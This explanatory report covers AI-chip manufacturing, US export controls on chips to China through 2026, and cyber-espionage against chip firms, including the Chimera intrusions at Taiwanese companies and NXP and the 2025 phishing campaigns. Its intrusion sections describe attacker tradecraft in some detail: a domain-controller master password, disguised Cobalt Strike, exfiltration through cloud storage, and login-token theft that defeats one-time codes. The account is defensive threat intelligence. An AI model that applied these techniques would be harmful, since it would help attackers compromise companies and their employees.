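# Cyber operations against semiconductor firms and the control of AI compute

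## How AI chips are made and how access to them is controlled

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of accelerators or more. Few firms can design a competitive accelerator, fewer can manufacture one, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Because there are so few suppliers, the United States has been able to limit what other countries, above all China, can do with AI by restricting who may buy the chips and the equipment for making them. The scarcity of suppliers also makes these firms attractive targets for theft. Outsiders have broken into their networks (intrusion), and employees and suppliers have stolen secrets they were authorized to access (insider theft).

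An attack of this kind can fail at several points before it gives a rival a working chip. The attacker may never get in, may get in and take nothing, or may steal files that nobody in the attacker's country can use to make anything. How much the files are worth depends on what they contain and how chips are made.

### From design to finished accelerator

Nvidia's H200 is a useful example because it is central to the current American rules on chip sales to China. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory. Its engineers describe the chip's behaviour in source code and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the code into a layout, a geometric drawing of some 80 billion transistors and the wires between them. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of that software. The manufacturer gives the engineers a design kit that specifies which shapes its production line can print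 and how the resulting transistors will behave. A layout made for one manufacturer's line cannot be used on another's without extensive redesign, which limits what a thief can do with it.

The finished layout goes to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC is a foundry, a firm that runs fabs (chip factories) for outside customers. The layout becomes a set of photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. In the fab, one machine coats a 300-millimetre silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, and another projects a mask's pattern onto it. Other machines etch the uncovered areas, deposit new material, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and measure the result. The cycle repeats for each layer, and a wafer typically spends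 about three months on the production line. The industry groups these production methods into generations called nodes, each named by a nominal size. The H200 belongs to TSMC's 5-nanometre family.

The fab buys its machines from equipment makers. ASML is the only company that sells EUV lithography scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print a chip's finest layers. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading suppliers of etching and deposition machines. KLA, also American, is the leading supplier of inspection machines.

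While the chips, called dies at this stage, are still on the wafer, a tester checks each one electrically through fine probes. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of these testers. The dies that pass are combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast enough to keep them supplied with data. Each HBM stack consists of several memory dies with thousands of vertical connections running through them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. For the H200, TSMC places the processor and six HBM stacks side by side on a slab of silicon that wires them together, then mounts the assembly on a base. The package goes through a final test before a server maker builds it into a machine.

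The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, lists much the same links in the supply chain and adds materials such as metals, gases and light-sensitive chemicals. Each of these suppliers has secrets that the others lack, so Nvidia, for example, does not know how to run TSMC's production line, and TSMC could not build an ASML scanner.

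### Design data, process knowledge and tacit knowledge

To make a working chip at a given node, a fab also needs process knowledge that the outline above leaves out: the machine settings, the order of the steps, the materials and the fixes for defects.

One of the many hundreds of steps in making a chip is etching a narrow, deep hole through an insulating film so that metal can reach a transistor underneath. The recipe sets the gas mixture, pressure, electrical power, wafer temperature and time. If the etch is too short, the hole stays closed and the circuit doesn't work, and if it is too long, it eats into the transistor. The right time depends on how thick a film the previous machine laid down, and the etch leaves residue that the next step has to clean off. Engineers therefore cannot perfect the steps one at a time. They run batches of wafers with slightly different settings, measure them,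 cut failed chips open under an electron microscope, and adjust the settings. They repeat this for months or years, until the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is high enough to be profitable.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. If a line has 1,000 steps and each leaves a given die unharmed 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of the dies survive all of them (0.999 to the power of 1,000). At 99.99 per cent a step, about 90 per cent survive. Engineers more often count fatal defects per unit of area. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random, the yield is

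Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The H200's processor is a very large die, a little over 8 square centimetres, and roughly sixty fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre the formula gives a yield of about 44 per cent, or some 27 good dies. With 0.5 it gives under 2 per cent, or one. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre on the same dirty line would still yield about 60 per cent. Designers soften the penalty by adding spare cores and switching off faulty ones, but the point stands that a fab can be good enough for phones and hopeless for large AI chips.

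Some of what these firms know is stored in files. A chip designer has source code and layouts. A fab has recipes, the full sequence of manufacturing steps, material specifications, and years of measurements and defect reports. An equipment maker has mechanical drawings and the software that runs its machines. An intruder who reaches the right server can copy any of this in hours, and the owner may not notice because the original files are still there.

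The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and files do not contain. An engineer looks at a map of failed dies and recognises a worn part in a particular machine; a technician knows how an etching chamber will behave in the first hours after cleaning. Recipes record the settings that worked, but seldom all the settings that failed or the reasons. Intel's experience suggests that this knowledge can matter even within one company. When Intel moved production methods between its own fabs, it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly!, under which the receiving fab reproduced the original's equipment and settings, including details with no known effect on the product, because the engineers could not be sure which differences were harmless. Intel did this even though it had all of its own files and could send its own staff. A thief would have only some of the files, might have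 different machines, and could not consult the engineers.

Stolen files can still help a competent fab, which can skip many experiments if it learns which material or sequence of steps worked. But the gain depends on absorption, the thief's ability to turn stolen information into working production, which varies with the staff and machines already in place.

### What export controls restrict

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, machines, software or know-how to named countries or firms. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers them. It can require a licence for a type of product, for a destination, or for any firm on its Entity List. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, which can include chips that a Taiwanese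 foundry makes for a Chinese customer.

Finished chips are the most visible target of export controls. BIS measures them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A separate control covers HBM, because a country that could make processors but not HBM would still be short of accelerators. Controls on manufacturing machines cover EUV scanners and many less advanced tools, and the US has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their rules closer to its own.

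Controls on design software have been less steady. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS told suppliers in 2025 that they would need licences to sell it to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. That month, Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of its design tools between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university on the Entity List.

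Services performed by people are the least familiar category and perhaps an underrated one, because much of the know-how is tacit. An engineer who installs a machine or fixes a failing process passes on knowledge that no shipment contains. The October 2022 rule restricted American participation in advanced chip production at Chinese facilities, and the law firm Gibson Dunn called the rule as a whole an "effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022). In September 2025, however, the Congressional Research Service still listed training for Chinese staff among the parts of the supply chain open to China.

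The controls also cover technical information. Sending a controlled recipe to a Chinese fab can require a licence, just as sending a machine can. Someone who steals the recipe bypasses the licensing process.

### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rule covered Nvidia's best accelerators at the time, the A100 and H100, so the company produced variants for China with slower links between chips. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100.

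A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the 2022 rule to cover the variants. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set new thresholds that took account of total processing performance and performance relative to chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less computing power but fast memory. The 2023 changes also applied to Chinese firms' operations abroad. BIS had to restate this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), which explains that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located.

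In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more manufacturing machines, and clarified existing controls on the software keys that unlock design and other tools. It also added 140 Chinese entities to its Entity List. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries worldwide into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

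The US then both tightened and loosened its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for the H20, and in August 2025 approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. In September it applied the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, and in November it suspended that change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. On 8 December 2025, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced that the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X could be exported to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee.

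The most recent large change concerns chips that Chinese companies use remotely, for example by renting computing power in a Malaysian data centre to train a model. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s on Nvidia's published figures) to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster analyses the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, makes it harder for foundries and packaging firms to treat chips from unapproved designers as harmless, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

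American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. BIS placed Megaspeed on the Entity List on 24 November, according to the news aggregator Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*. The company says its business is lawful.

### What may go to China now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets out the current terms. BIS considers licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Based on the makers' specifications, Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is just within the limits,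 while Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 and 8,000, is well above them. If a chip above the limits needs a licence, BIS presumes it will deny the application.

An exporter of an eligible chip must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity from them. The total processing performance of a chip model sent to China may not exceed half the total that the maker has shipped of that model for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, keep military users out and describe its physical security, and the exporter must list remote users in seven countries, including China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s from Taiwan first pass through American customs, where they incur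 the 25 per cent tariff.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had stopped and gave no reason. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants less dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the start of December 2026, American law still allowed licensed sales of H200-class chips to China, but Nvidia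 was making none.

### Why compute looks governable

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to the chips it needs. Its advocates argue that chips are easier to control than the other inputs because they are physical objects that have to be shipped across borders, draw a great deal of power once installed, and can be counted by a government. A training method, by contrast, can spread through a published paper, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The January 2026 rule depends on chips being physical, since it caps exports at half of domestic use and involves sending samples to a laboratory, neither of which would work for an algorithm. The November 2026 rule also abolished the separate export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so American policy now relies even more on controlling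 hardware.

The supply chain is so concentrated that a regulator who can reach Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three makers of HBM can influence the supply of nearly all the world's AI chips without inspecting thousands of buyers. Some proposals would also track chips after sale, for instance through location checks built into the chip.

Smuggling and remote access are weaknesses in this scheme, and critics in Congress have pressed both issues. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes Representative Michael Lawler, the sponsor of a bill on remote access, calling the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. But even a smuggled or rented H200 was made at a foundry that the United States can influence, so regulators can tighten licences, blacklist an intermediary or ask the maker to sell fewer chips.

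They can do none of this with an accelerator that a Chinese firm designs and a Chinese fab produces with Chinese memory, because such a chip crosses no border and appears in no American company's sales records. The case for compute governance therefore assumes that, although Huawei already sells its own AI chips, rivals cannot soon make comparable chips in comparable numbers. Withholding chipmaking machines and HBM helps keep that assumption true. Knowledge is harder to withhold, because people can copy it over a network or carry it in their heads.

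## The Chimera intrusions in Taiwan and at NXP

In 2018 and 2019, intruders copied files over the internet from chip firms around Hsinchu, the northern Taiwanese city where TSMC has its headquarters. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, investigated several of the break-ins and published its findings in 2020 as the *Chimera APT Threat Report*. (APT, short for advanced persistent threat, is a security term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time, usually to spy.) CyCraft named the group Chimera, after the composite monster of Greek myth, because its most distinctive tool combined pieces of two existing hacking programs. Investigators have since used the same name for a longer break-in at NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars, payment cards and phones, where the intruders had access from late 2017 to early 2020.

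### Two cases from Hsinchu

CyCraft's analysts examined more than 30,000 computers at several companies and described two cases in detail. They did not name the two victims, saying only that each was a world leader in its market segment with its main research centre in Taiwan.

Case A lasted two days, 9 and 10 December 2019. The company was already paying CyCraft to scan its machines, so the analysts could reconstruct the attack almost step by step. The intruder used an employee's username and password to log in to the firm's VPN, which lets staff reach the office network from outside. From there the intruder took over one computer and, six minutes later, planted a remote-control program on a server. Within about 18 minutes of the first login, the server was in contact with machines outside the company and the intruder was installing a tool for packing up files. The intruder then copied the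 database of everyone's account names and scrambled passwords in order to crack the passwords elsewhere. By the end, the intruder controlled 15 machines and 6 user accounts.

The harm this did is less clear, because the account database is the only stolen data that CyCraft identifies in Case A. CyCraft says in *Taiwan High-Tech Ecosystem Targeted by Foreign APT Group* that the defenders let the intruder continue for a time so they could study malware they had not seen before, then shut the attack down. It adds that customers who had bought its round-the-clock service were not penetrated as deeply. The case studies are therefore partly advertising, but CyCraft also published file fingerprints and server addresses that other defenders can compare with their own records.

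In Case B, nobody was monitoring the company's network. In November 2019 the company noticed odd activity during a network upgrade and called in CyCraft. The analysts initially estimated that the intruders had been in the network from 7 October 2018 to 18 November 2019, a little over thirteen months, and had compromised 24 machines and 8 accounts. On about ten of the machines, the malicious code ran only in memory, where a disk scan would miss it. Two of those ten were the central servers that check passwords for the whole network. Because so much time had passed, the analysts could not determine how the intruders first got in, but they suggested stolen passwords or phishing emails.

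*Operation Chimera*, a talk that Chen, Lin and Jiang of CyCraft gave at the Black Hat security conference in August 2020, revised the figures. It dated the activity from August 2018 to December 2019 and counted 14 compromised machines and nine data leaks. It also gave a different account of the discovery, in which the victim had joined its network to a business partner's and the partner noticed strange activity coming across the link. The two accounts are compatible if the link was part of the upgrade, but the machine counts conflict, so it is safer to rely on the general picture of an intruder who was inside the network for more than a year.

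The intruders came back about once a quarter, in November 2018 and then in March, June and September 2019, to collect whatever was new. They seem to have wanted a regular supply of the firm's work in progress, since a thief after the files for one product would have had little reason to return.

The number of firms the group entered is also uncertain. CyCraft investigated at least three and found identical copies of the remote-control program in three or more. Feedback after its first publication raised the total to more than seven, but the slides from the Black Hat talk describe these firms as "targeted" in one place and "compromised" in another, and only "compromised" would mean that the intruders got in. Chen and colleagues say the group also went after the leading firms' subsidiaries, partners and competitors.

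### How the intruders passed for staff

Defenders look for known malicious files, bursts of failed logins and traffic to suspicious addresses. The Chimera intruders produced few of these signs because they worked mostly with passwords, programs and services that the victims' own staff might have used.

CyCraft believes the VPN password in Case A came from an earlier breach elsewhere. Many people reuse passwords, so passwords stolen from a social network will open some work accounts. An intruder who logs in this way appears in the records as an employee working from home.

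The master login was more ingenious. On a Windows network, central servers called domain controllers check everyone's password. An intruder who gains an administrator's rights on one of them can alter the checking program while it runs. The server then still accepts each employee's own password and rejects wrong ones, but it also accepts one extra password, known only to the intruder, for any account. Staff notice nothing, and the records show only successful logins. Resetting every password in the company does not lock the intruder out, because the extra one is not stored with the rest. Restarting the server removes the alteration, which exists only in memory, but companies seldom restart domain controllers. Another security firm, Dell Secureworks, had described a "skeleton key" of this kind some years earlier. Chimera's version added borrowed code that evaded common security products.

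The group controlled the compromised machines with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that companies buy to test their defences. The intruders disguised it as Google's software updater and put the controlling servers on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A company can hardly block Google, and an office computer that contacts Google looks normal. The intruders took stolen files out by a similar route, after compressing and encrypting them with a renamed copy of a common archiving program. At a third Taiwanese firm, the researchers found a purpose-built tool that uploaded files to Google Drive, Dropbox or OneDrive.

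CyCraft observed that chip firms had put more effort into protecting factory machinery than office networks. That was understandable, since a virus had halted some of TSMC's plants in 2018. But it also helped the attackers, because chip designs and source code are kept largely on office networks.

### From an airline to NXP

Chimera was active in Europe before CyCraft named it. In the autumn of 2019 Transavia, a Dutch airline owned by KLM, noticed a break-in at its reservation systems. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated and found traffic between the intruders and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its head office. The trade publication Computable gives this account, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC. NXP learned of the compromise in January 2020 and also hired Fox-IT. Its own monitoring had missed the intruders for more than two years, and they were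 discovered only because of the Transavia break-in.

In January 2021 Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, published a technical report on the group, *Abusing Cloud Services to Fly Under the Radar*. Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry* (2021) reports that the two companies found the group in several clients' networks between October 2019 and April 2020, and that it had gone undetected for up to three years. In SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms*, Christo Butcher, Fox-IT's head of threat intelligence, says that intruders more often go unnoticed for weeks or months.

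The European break-ins started a step earlier than Case A. The intruders took usernames and passwords from public leaks and tried them on employees' webmail and online storage. They searched the accounts they opened for instructions on reaching the company's internal network. At one victim they found a document describing the VPN and logged in through it within the hour. The VPN also required a code sent by text message, but the intruders had added their own phone number to the employee's account, so they received the code. They then looked for an administrator's account and spread through the network from there.

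Fox-IT and NCC Group did not name NXP and mentioned only a company in the European semiconductor industry, although Transavia had already made its own breach public (van Gerven, *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*). Marc Hijink named NXP in an NRC article in November 2023. He wrote that the intrusion began in October 2017, and that the intruders got in with passwords from old leaks at services such as LinkedIn and Facebook and returned every few weeks. They copied mailboxes and network drives and moved the data out through commercial cloud storage.

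NXP responded by monitoring its network more closely and making it harder for staff to download or copy data. It also warned its suppliers, including ASML. These accounts contain no evidence that the intruders reached ASML through NXP. But a customer's mailboxes contain years of correspondence with suppliers, which could help someone write a convincing email to one of them.

### What NXP told investors

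NXP disclosed the breach in its *Form 10-K* for 2019, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator because its shares trade on Nasdaq. It filed the report within weeks of discovering the breach, which it covered in a few sentences on page 20, in a long list of risks to the business. NXP wrote that in January 2020 it had become aware of "a compromise of certain of our systems", and that it did not believe the compromise had materially harmed the business. It added that the investigation was still going on and that "we are continuing to evaluate the amount and type of data compromised".

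A careful investor would have learned from NXP's filing that someone had broken in and that data was involved, but not that the intruders had been inside for over two years, that they were after intellectual property, or that investigators suspected a group working in Chinese interests. NXP may not have known all of this when it filed. It had more time to find out before its reports for 2020 and 2021, in which it again said there had been no material damage, according to Innovation Origins' *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years long grip on Dutch chip giant*. When NRC published its story, NXP confirmed that the intruders had taken intellectual property but maintained that the damage was not material.

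Both statements can be true. In securities law, "material" means roughly "important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision." NXP had revenue of $8.9 billion in 2019. A foreign rival could learn much from its files without changing that figure for years, and a government worried about losing technology abroad would care about the theft whether or not the share price moved. We can therefore infer little from the phrase about how useful the files were to whoever received them.

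### Whether the files held process knowledge

The evidence of what was stolen from the Taiwanese firms consists mainly of file names. CyCraft published a handful from Case B with the identifying words removed: a project roadmap, a backup of someone's working files, a folder of settings for a chip and its software development kit (SDK), an SDK installation guide, and a training presentation on a product. An SDK is the set of programs and manuals that a chip firm's customers use to write software for its chips. Judging by the names, CyCraft thought the stolen material seemed to include chip documents, SDKs and source code. More broadly, it said the group was after documents on chips, SDKs, designs and source code.

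The Case B victim probably designed chips, whether or not it also made them, because a pure foundry would have little use for an SDK of its own. An installation guide has modest value, since customers receive it anyway. Source code is worth much more, and a competitor can learn from a roadmap what to prepare for. None of the published names suggests process knowledge, but the list is only a sample, and CyCraft may have left out or never identified a folder of process recipes. Many of the Taiwanese firms kept their factory equipment on a separate network, which may have put some process data out of reach, although engineers also write about their processes on office computers.

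NXP is a harder case because it has factories. In its annual report for 2019, NXP states that its own plants meet most of its production needs, and it lists "fabrication processes" along with designs among the secrets it has to protect. The intruders were therefore inside a company that held process knowledge, but it is unknown whether they took any. Van Gerven, citing NRC, reports that "large amounts" of sensitive data left the network, but that it is unclear which designs, software or other intellectual property the data included. Butcher says such groups seek designs for coming chip products and research results that may underlie future generations of technology, which could include process work. He was describing the interests of such intruders in general, not what they took from NXP.

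The mailboxes may have contained know-how that no formal document records. Engineers' emails about a batch of bad wafers, for example, may describe failed experiments and the reasoning that recipes leave out. Someone who read two years of that correspondence could pick up fragments of this knowledge, though none of the reporting on NRC's investigation shows that anyone did.

Even a complete set of NXP's recipes would not help much with making AI accelerators, because the company's own fabs use far older nodes than the one TSMC uses for the H200. The most useful files on NXP's servers for that purpose might have been those from other companies. NXP outsources part of its manufacturing, so it may have held foundries' design kits, from which an outsider could learn what a foundry can achieve, but not how to run its production line. The accounts of the breach do not mention any such kits among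 the stolen files.

### Whether anyone could copy NXP's chips

NXP said it did not notify the public because it saw little risk that anyone would use the data to replicate its designs, according to SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack*. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers sneakily stole secrets from Dutch chip company* reports something similar. Both outlets took this from Tom's Hardware's coverage of the NRC article, so English readers have received NXP's argument third-hand and without its details.

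There are good reasons to believe it. Layouts do not transfer easily between production lines, and many of NXP's products depend on its own processes. Copied chips would also be hard to sell. In its annual report, written for investors rather than in response to a hack, NXP says that carmakers put chips through strict qualification, demand zero-defect quality and take a long time to design them into vehicles. A firm that perfectly copied an NXP radar chip would still have to persuade a carmaker to trust the copy.

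However, a thief could profit from the files without replicating a chip. Engineers at a competent rival could study how NXP solved a difficult circuit problem and use the idea in a design for their own production line. They could also learn which products NXP planned to launch, and when. Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?* raises another use, which requires no factory. NXP makes the security chips in transport passes and hotel keys, and supplies components for Apple Pay. Understanding how such a chip protects its secrets makes it easier to attack. Techzine also suggests that Chinese makers of electric cars could have gained from NXP's automotive designs, but offers no evidence that any of them received the files.

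NXP also had strong reasons to play the matter down. Gerben Everts, director of the Dutch investors' association VEB, told the news site DataNews that the damage could still be "enormous" if Apple, for instance, came to doubt the chips and ended its cooperation. Techzine points out that NXP had an interest in describing the theft as harmless to protect its share price. NXP's own staff and Fox-IT, which NXP had hired, know the most about what was taken, and neither has published an inventory.

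NXP is probably right that copying its chips wholesale would be difficult. None of the reporting from November 2023, more than three years after the clean-up, points to a Chinese product derived from the stolen data. That does not show that the data was useless, because borrowed ideas leave few traces in a finished chip and a car part can take years to reach the market.

### The case for a Chinese group

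Statements that "Chinese hackers" stole from NXP combine three claims: that one group carried out all these intrusions, that its members worked from China, and that the Chinese state was behind them. The investigators were more sure of some of these claims than others.

CyCraft had "high confidence" that a single group was responsible for the intrusions in Taiwan, because the master-login tool and the other methods recurred across victims. Fox-IT and NCC Group had "moderate confidence" that one group, operating in Chinese interests, had carried out the intrusions they handled, because the servers and capabilities involved overlapped. None of these firms had seen all of the victims, so someone had to link the intrusions in Taiwan to the one at NXP.

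In January 2021, CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* compared the company's findings with the Fox-IT and NCC Group report and found that 42 of the 67 techniques seen in the two sets of cases were identical. It concluded, again with high confidence, that one group was responsible for both. Many of the 42 are weak evidence because almost any intruder uses them, such as listing user accounts or checking a computer's clock. Stronger evidence is that both investigations found the same tool for uploading files to cloud storage, with an identical digital fingerprint. However, the master login appeared only in the Taiwanese cases, and CyCraft cautions that China-linked groups share tools and perhaps personnel. The connection is likely, though shared tools would also explain some of the evidence.

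Evidence that the intruders were based in China accumulated slowly. In its first report, CyCraft wrote only "we suspect", and based that suspicion on the resemblance between the intruders' methods and those of earlier attacks. By August 2020, Chen and colleagues had found simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan, in material linked to the campaign. They had also realised that a program they had taken for a harmless network probe was Winnti, a backdoor used by several Chinese hacking groups. The intruders worked from 8.30 in the morning to 8.30 in the evening in the time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, with an hour off for lunch. They worked mostly from Monday to Friday and were most active on Wednesdays.

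The intruders' working hours are weak evidence of Chinese origin in the Taiwan case, because Taiwan and China share a time zone and anyone trying to pass for a Taiwanese employee would have kept the same hours. They are much stronger evidence at NXP. NRC found that the intruders controlled the company's computers during Chinese office hours, and 9 a.m. in Beijing is 2 or 3 a.m. in Eindhoven. Intruders trying to blend in with Dutch staff would have worked at other times. A group could fake its hours or plant Chinese text to cast blame on China, but keeping to a false schedule for two years would have been laborious.

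Innovation Origins reports that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD also links the group to China, but does not give the service's grounds. Other attributions are less independent than they seem. MITRE ATT&CK's *Chimera* (2020), an entry in a catalogue that security teams use worldwide, calls the group "a suspected China-based threat group", but relies on the CyCraft and Fox-IT reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), part of a tracker of state-sponsored operations, lists China as the suspected sponsor and the Dutch government's reaction as unknown. Its description of the breach follows the facts NRC published the same month.

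The role of the state is the least certain part. In 2020 CyCraft thought the motive most likely lay with competitors, or "possibly even nation-states", and the Black Hat speakers left the question open. SC Media noted that Fox-IT did not outright confirm state sponsorship. The airline data makes state involvement somewhat more likely. The group collected records from Transavia and other carriers showing where and when passengers had travelled or planned to travel, which would be useful to an intelligence service but not to a chip company. The simplest explanation is that the group worked for the Chinese state or under contract to it, though it may have been a business that stole to order for both kinds of customer. None of these investigators has identified who received the chip files or whether any Chinese engineer opened them.

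## The 2025 phishing campaigns against Taiwan's chip industry

In 2025, hacking groups tried to get into Taiwan's chip industry by phishing people who work in it or study it, which means sending messages that trick the recipient into opening a malicious file or giving away a password. The Chimera intruders had mostly logged in with passwords exposed in earlier breaches. The main account of the 2025 campaigns is *Phish and Chips*, published that July by the American email-security company Proofpoint. It describes phishing by three China-aligned groups between March and June 2025 and by a fourth group that Proofpoint had seen in October 2024.

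### Four groups and their lures

In May and June 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_FistBump sent phishing emails to recruiters at Taiwanese firms that make, package and test chips, and at their suppliers. (The prefix UNK_ marks a group that Proofpoint has not tracked long enough to number.) Recruiters make good targets because their job involves opening attachments from strangers. The sender posed as a job-seeking graduate student at National Taiwan University and used genuine university accounts, which the group had probably hijacked. One subject line advertised a candidate in materials analysis and process optimisation, and another a "bumping engineer", who forms the tiny solder bumps that connect a chip to its package.

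The attachment led to a compressed folder containing a shortcut disguised as a PDF. The shortcut opened a plausible CV and also started a legitimate, digitally signed program, which loaded a malicious component planted beside it. The computer therefore appeared to be running trusted software. At first the component was Cobalt Strike, the commercial testing tool that Chimera also used. In late May the group switched to Voldemort, a custom backdoor that receives commands through a Google Sheets spreadsheet, so its traffic resembles ordinary office work.

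Until then, Proofpoint had seen Voldemort used only by TA415, a Chinese state-sponsored group better known as APT41. TA415 had also phished Taiwanese chip firms from hijacked university accounts. But FistBump packed Cobalt Strike with simpler encryption than TA415 usually uses, and its malware connected to a fixed internet address, whereas TA415 tends to hide its servers behind the network company Cloudflare. Since Chinese groups often share tools, Proofpoint treated the two as separate for the time being.

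In April and May 2025, UNK_DropPitch wrote to financial analysts at large investment firms who cover Taiwanese chip and technology companies, posing as a fictitious investment firm that wanted to collaborate. Its "introduction document" installed HealthKick, a simple backdoor that runs commands and sends back the results. A campaign in late May used an even cruder program, which wrongly treated its own server's greeting as a command. Proofpoint inferred from typing errors that the operators were entering commands by hand. When a machine looked interesting, they installed a legitimate Intel remote-management tool.

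In March 2025, UNK_SparkyCarp tried to steal logins from staff at a Taiwanese chip company that it had also targeted in November 2024. It sent them false security warnings linking to a page that sat between the employee and the real login service. Such a page passes on whatever the employee types, including a one-time code, and can keep the token that the real service issues in return. With that token the attacker is logged in as the employee, so the one-time code does not protect the account.

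UNK_ColtCentury, the group from October 2024, sent friendly emails to legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organisation. The emails contained nothing malicious for a filter to detect. Proofpoint judged from the group's other activity that it was probably trying to start a conversation and later deliver SparkRAT, a remote-control program.

### What analysts, lawyers and suppliers know

Each of these people knows things that a chipmaker's rival would pay for, though none of them runs a production line. An analyst who covers TSMC estimates how many wafers it processes each month, who has ordered them, what yield it gets and when the next node will be ready. Clients see some of this in published notes, but the analyst's mailbox also holds drafts, spreadsheets and correspondence with companies and their suppliers. A Chinese chipmaker could use the estimates to judge what yield it needs to compete on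 cost, and a government planner could use them to see where American AI firms will run short of chips. A thief could also trade on the information, although Proofpoint thought espionage was the most likely motive in every campaign.

Lawyers hold patent drafts, supply contracts and export licence applications. If a chip firm sues a former employee over trade secrets, its lawyers have to establish exactly what the secrets are, so their files can show what the firm considers most valuable.

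Small suppliers may be the most useful targets, because some of them hold process knowledge. A company that makes a cleaning or polishing chemical knows its formula, the purity the fab requires and any changes it has requested. A sudden rise in orders may reveal that a new process is going into production. A testing or packaging firm sees which of its customers' chips fail, and often how. A supplier's email account is also useful for phishing the chipmaker, whose engineers expect messages from the supplier.

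TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told Reuters that a group it calls Amoeba launched a phishing attack in June 2025 against a chemical company with a critical role in the chip supply chain. The Reuters report, carried in Insurance Journal as *China-Linked Hackers Target Taiwan's Chip Industry With Increasing Attacks* (2025), does not name the company or indicate whether the attempt worked. *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics* (Paganini, 2025) lists Amoeba as another name for APT41. TeamT5 and Proofpoint may therefore have been watching related operations in the same month, though security firms' names for groups rarely match exactly.

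### How much the increase means

The study gives no total for the number of targets. Proofpoint's researchers gave Reuters the usual figure of 15 to 20 organisations. That figure covers small businesses, large global companies and analysts at one or more international banks with American headquarters, so the number of chipmakers is smaller. Mark Kelly, a Proofpoint researcher, said the groups sent one or two emails when they were targeting a particular person and as many as 80 when they wanted information from the company as a whole. According to Insurance Journal, Reuters could not identify the targets or determine whether any attempt had succeeded. TSMC declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes all forms of cyberattack.

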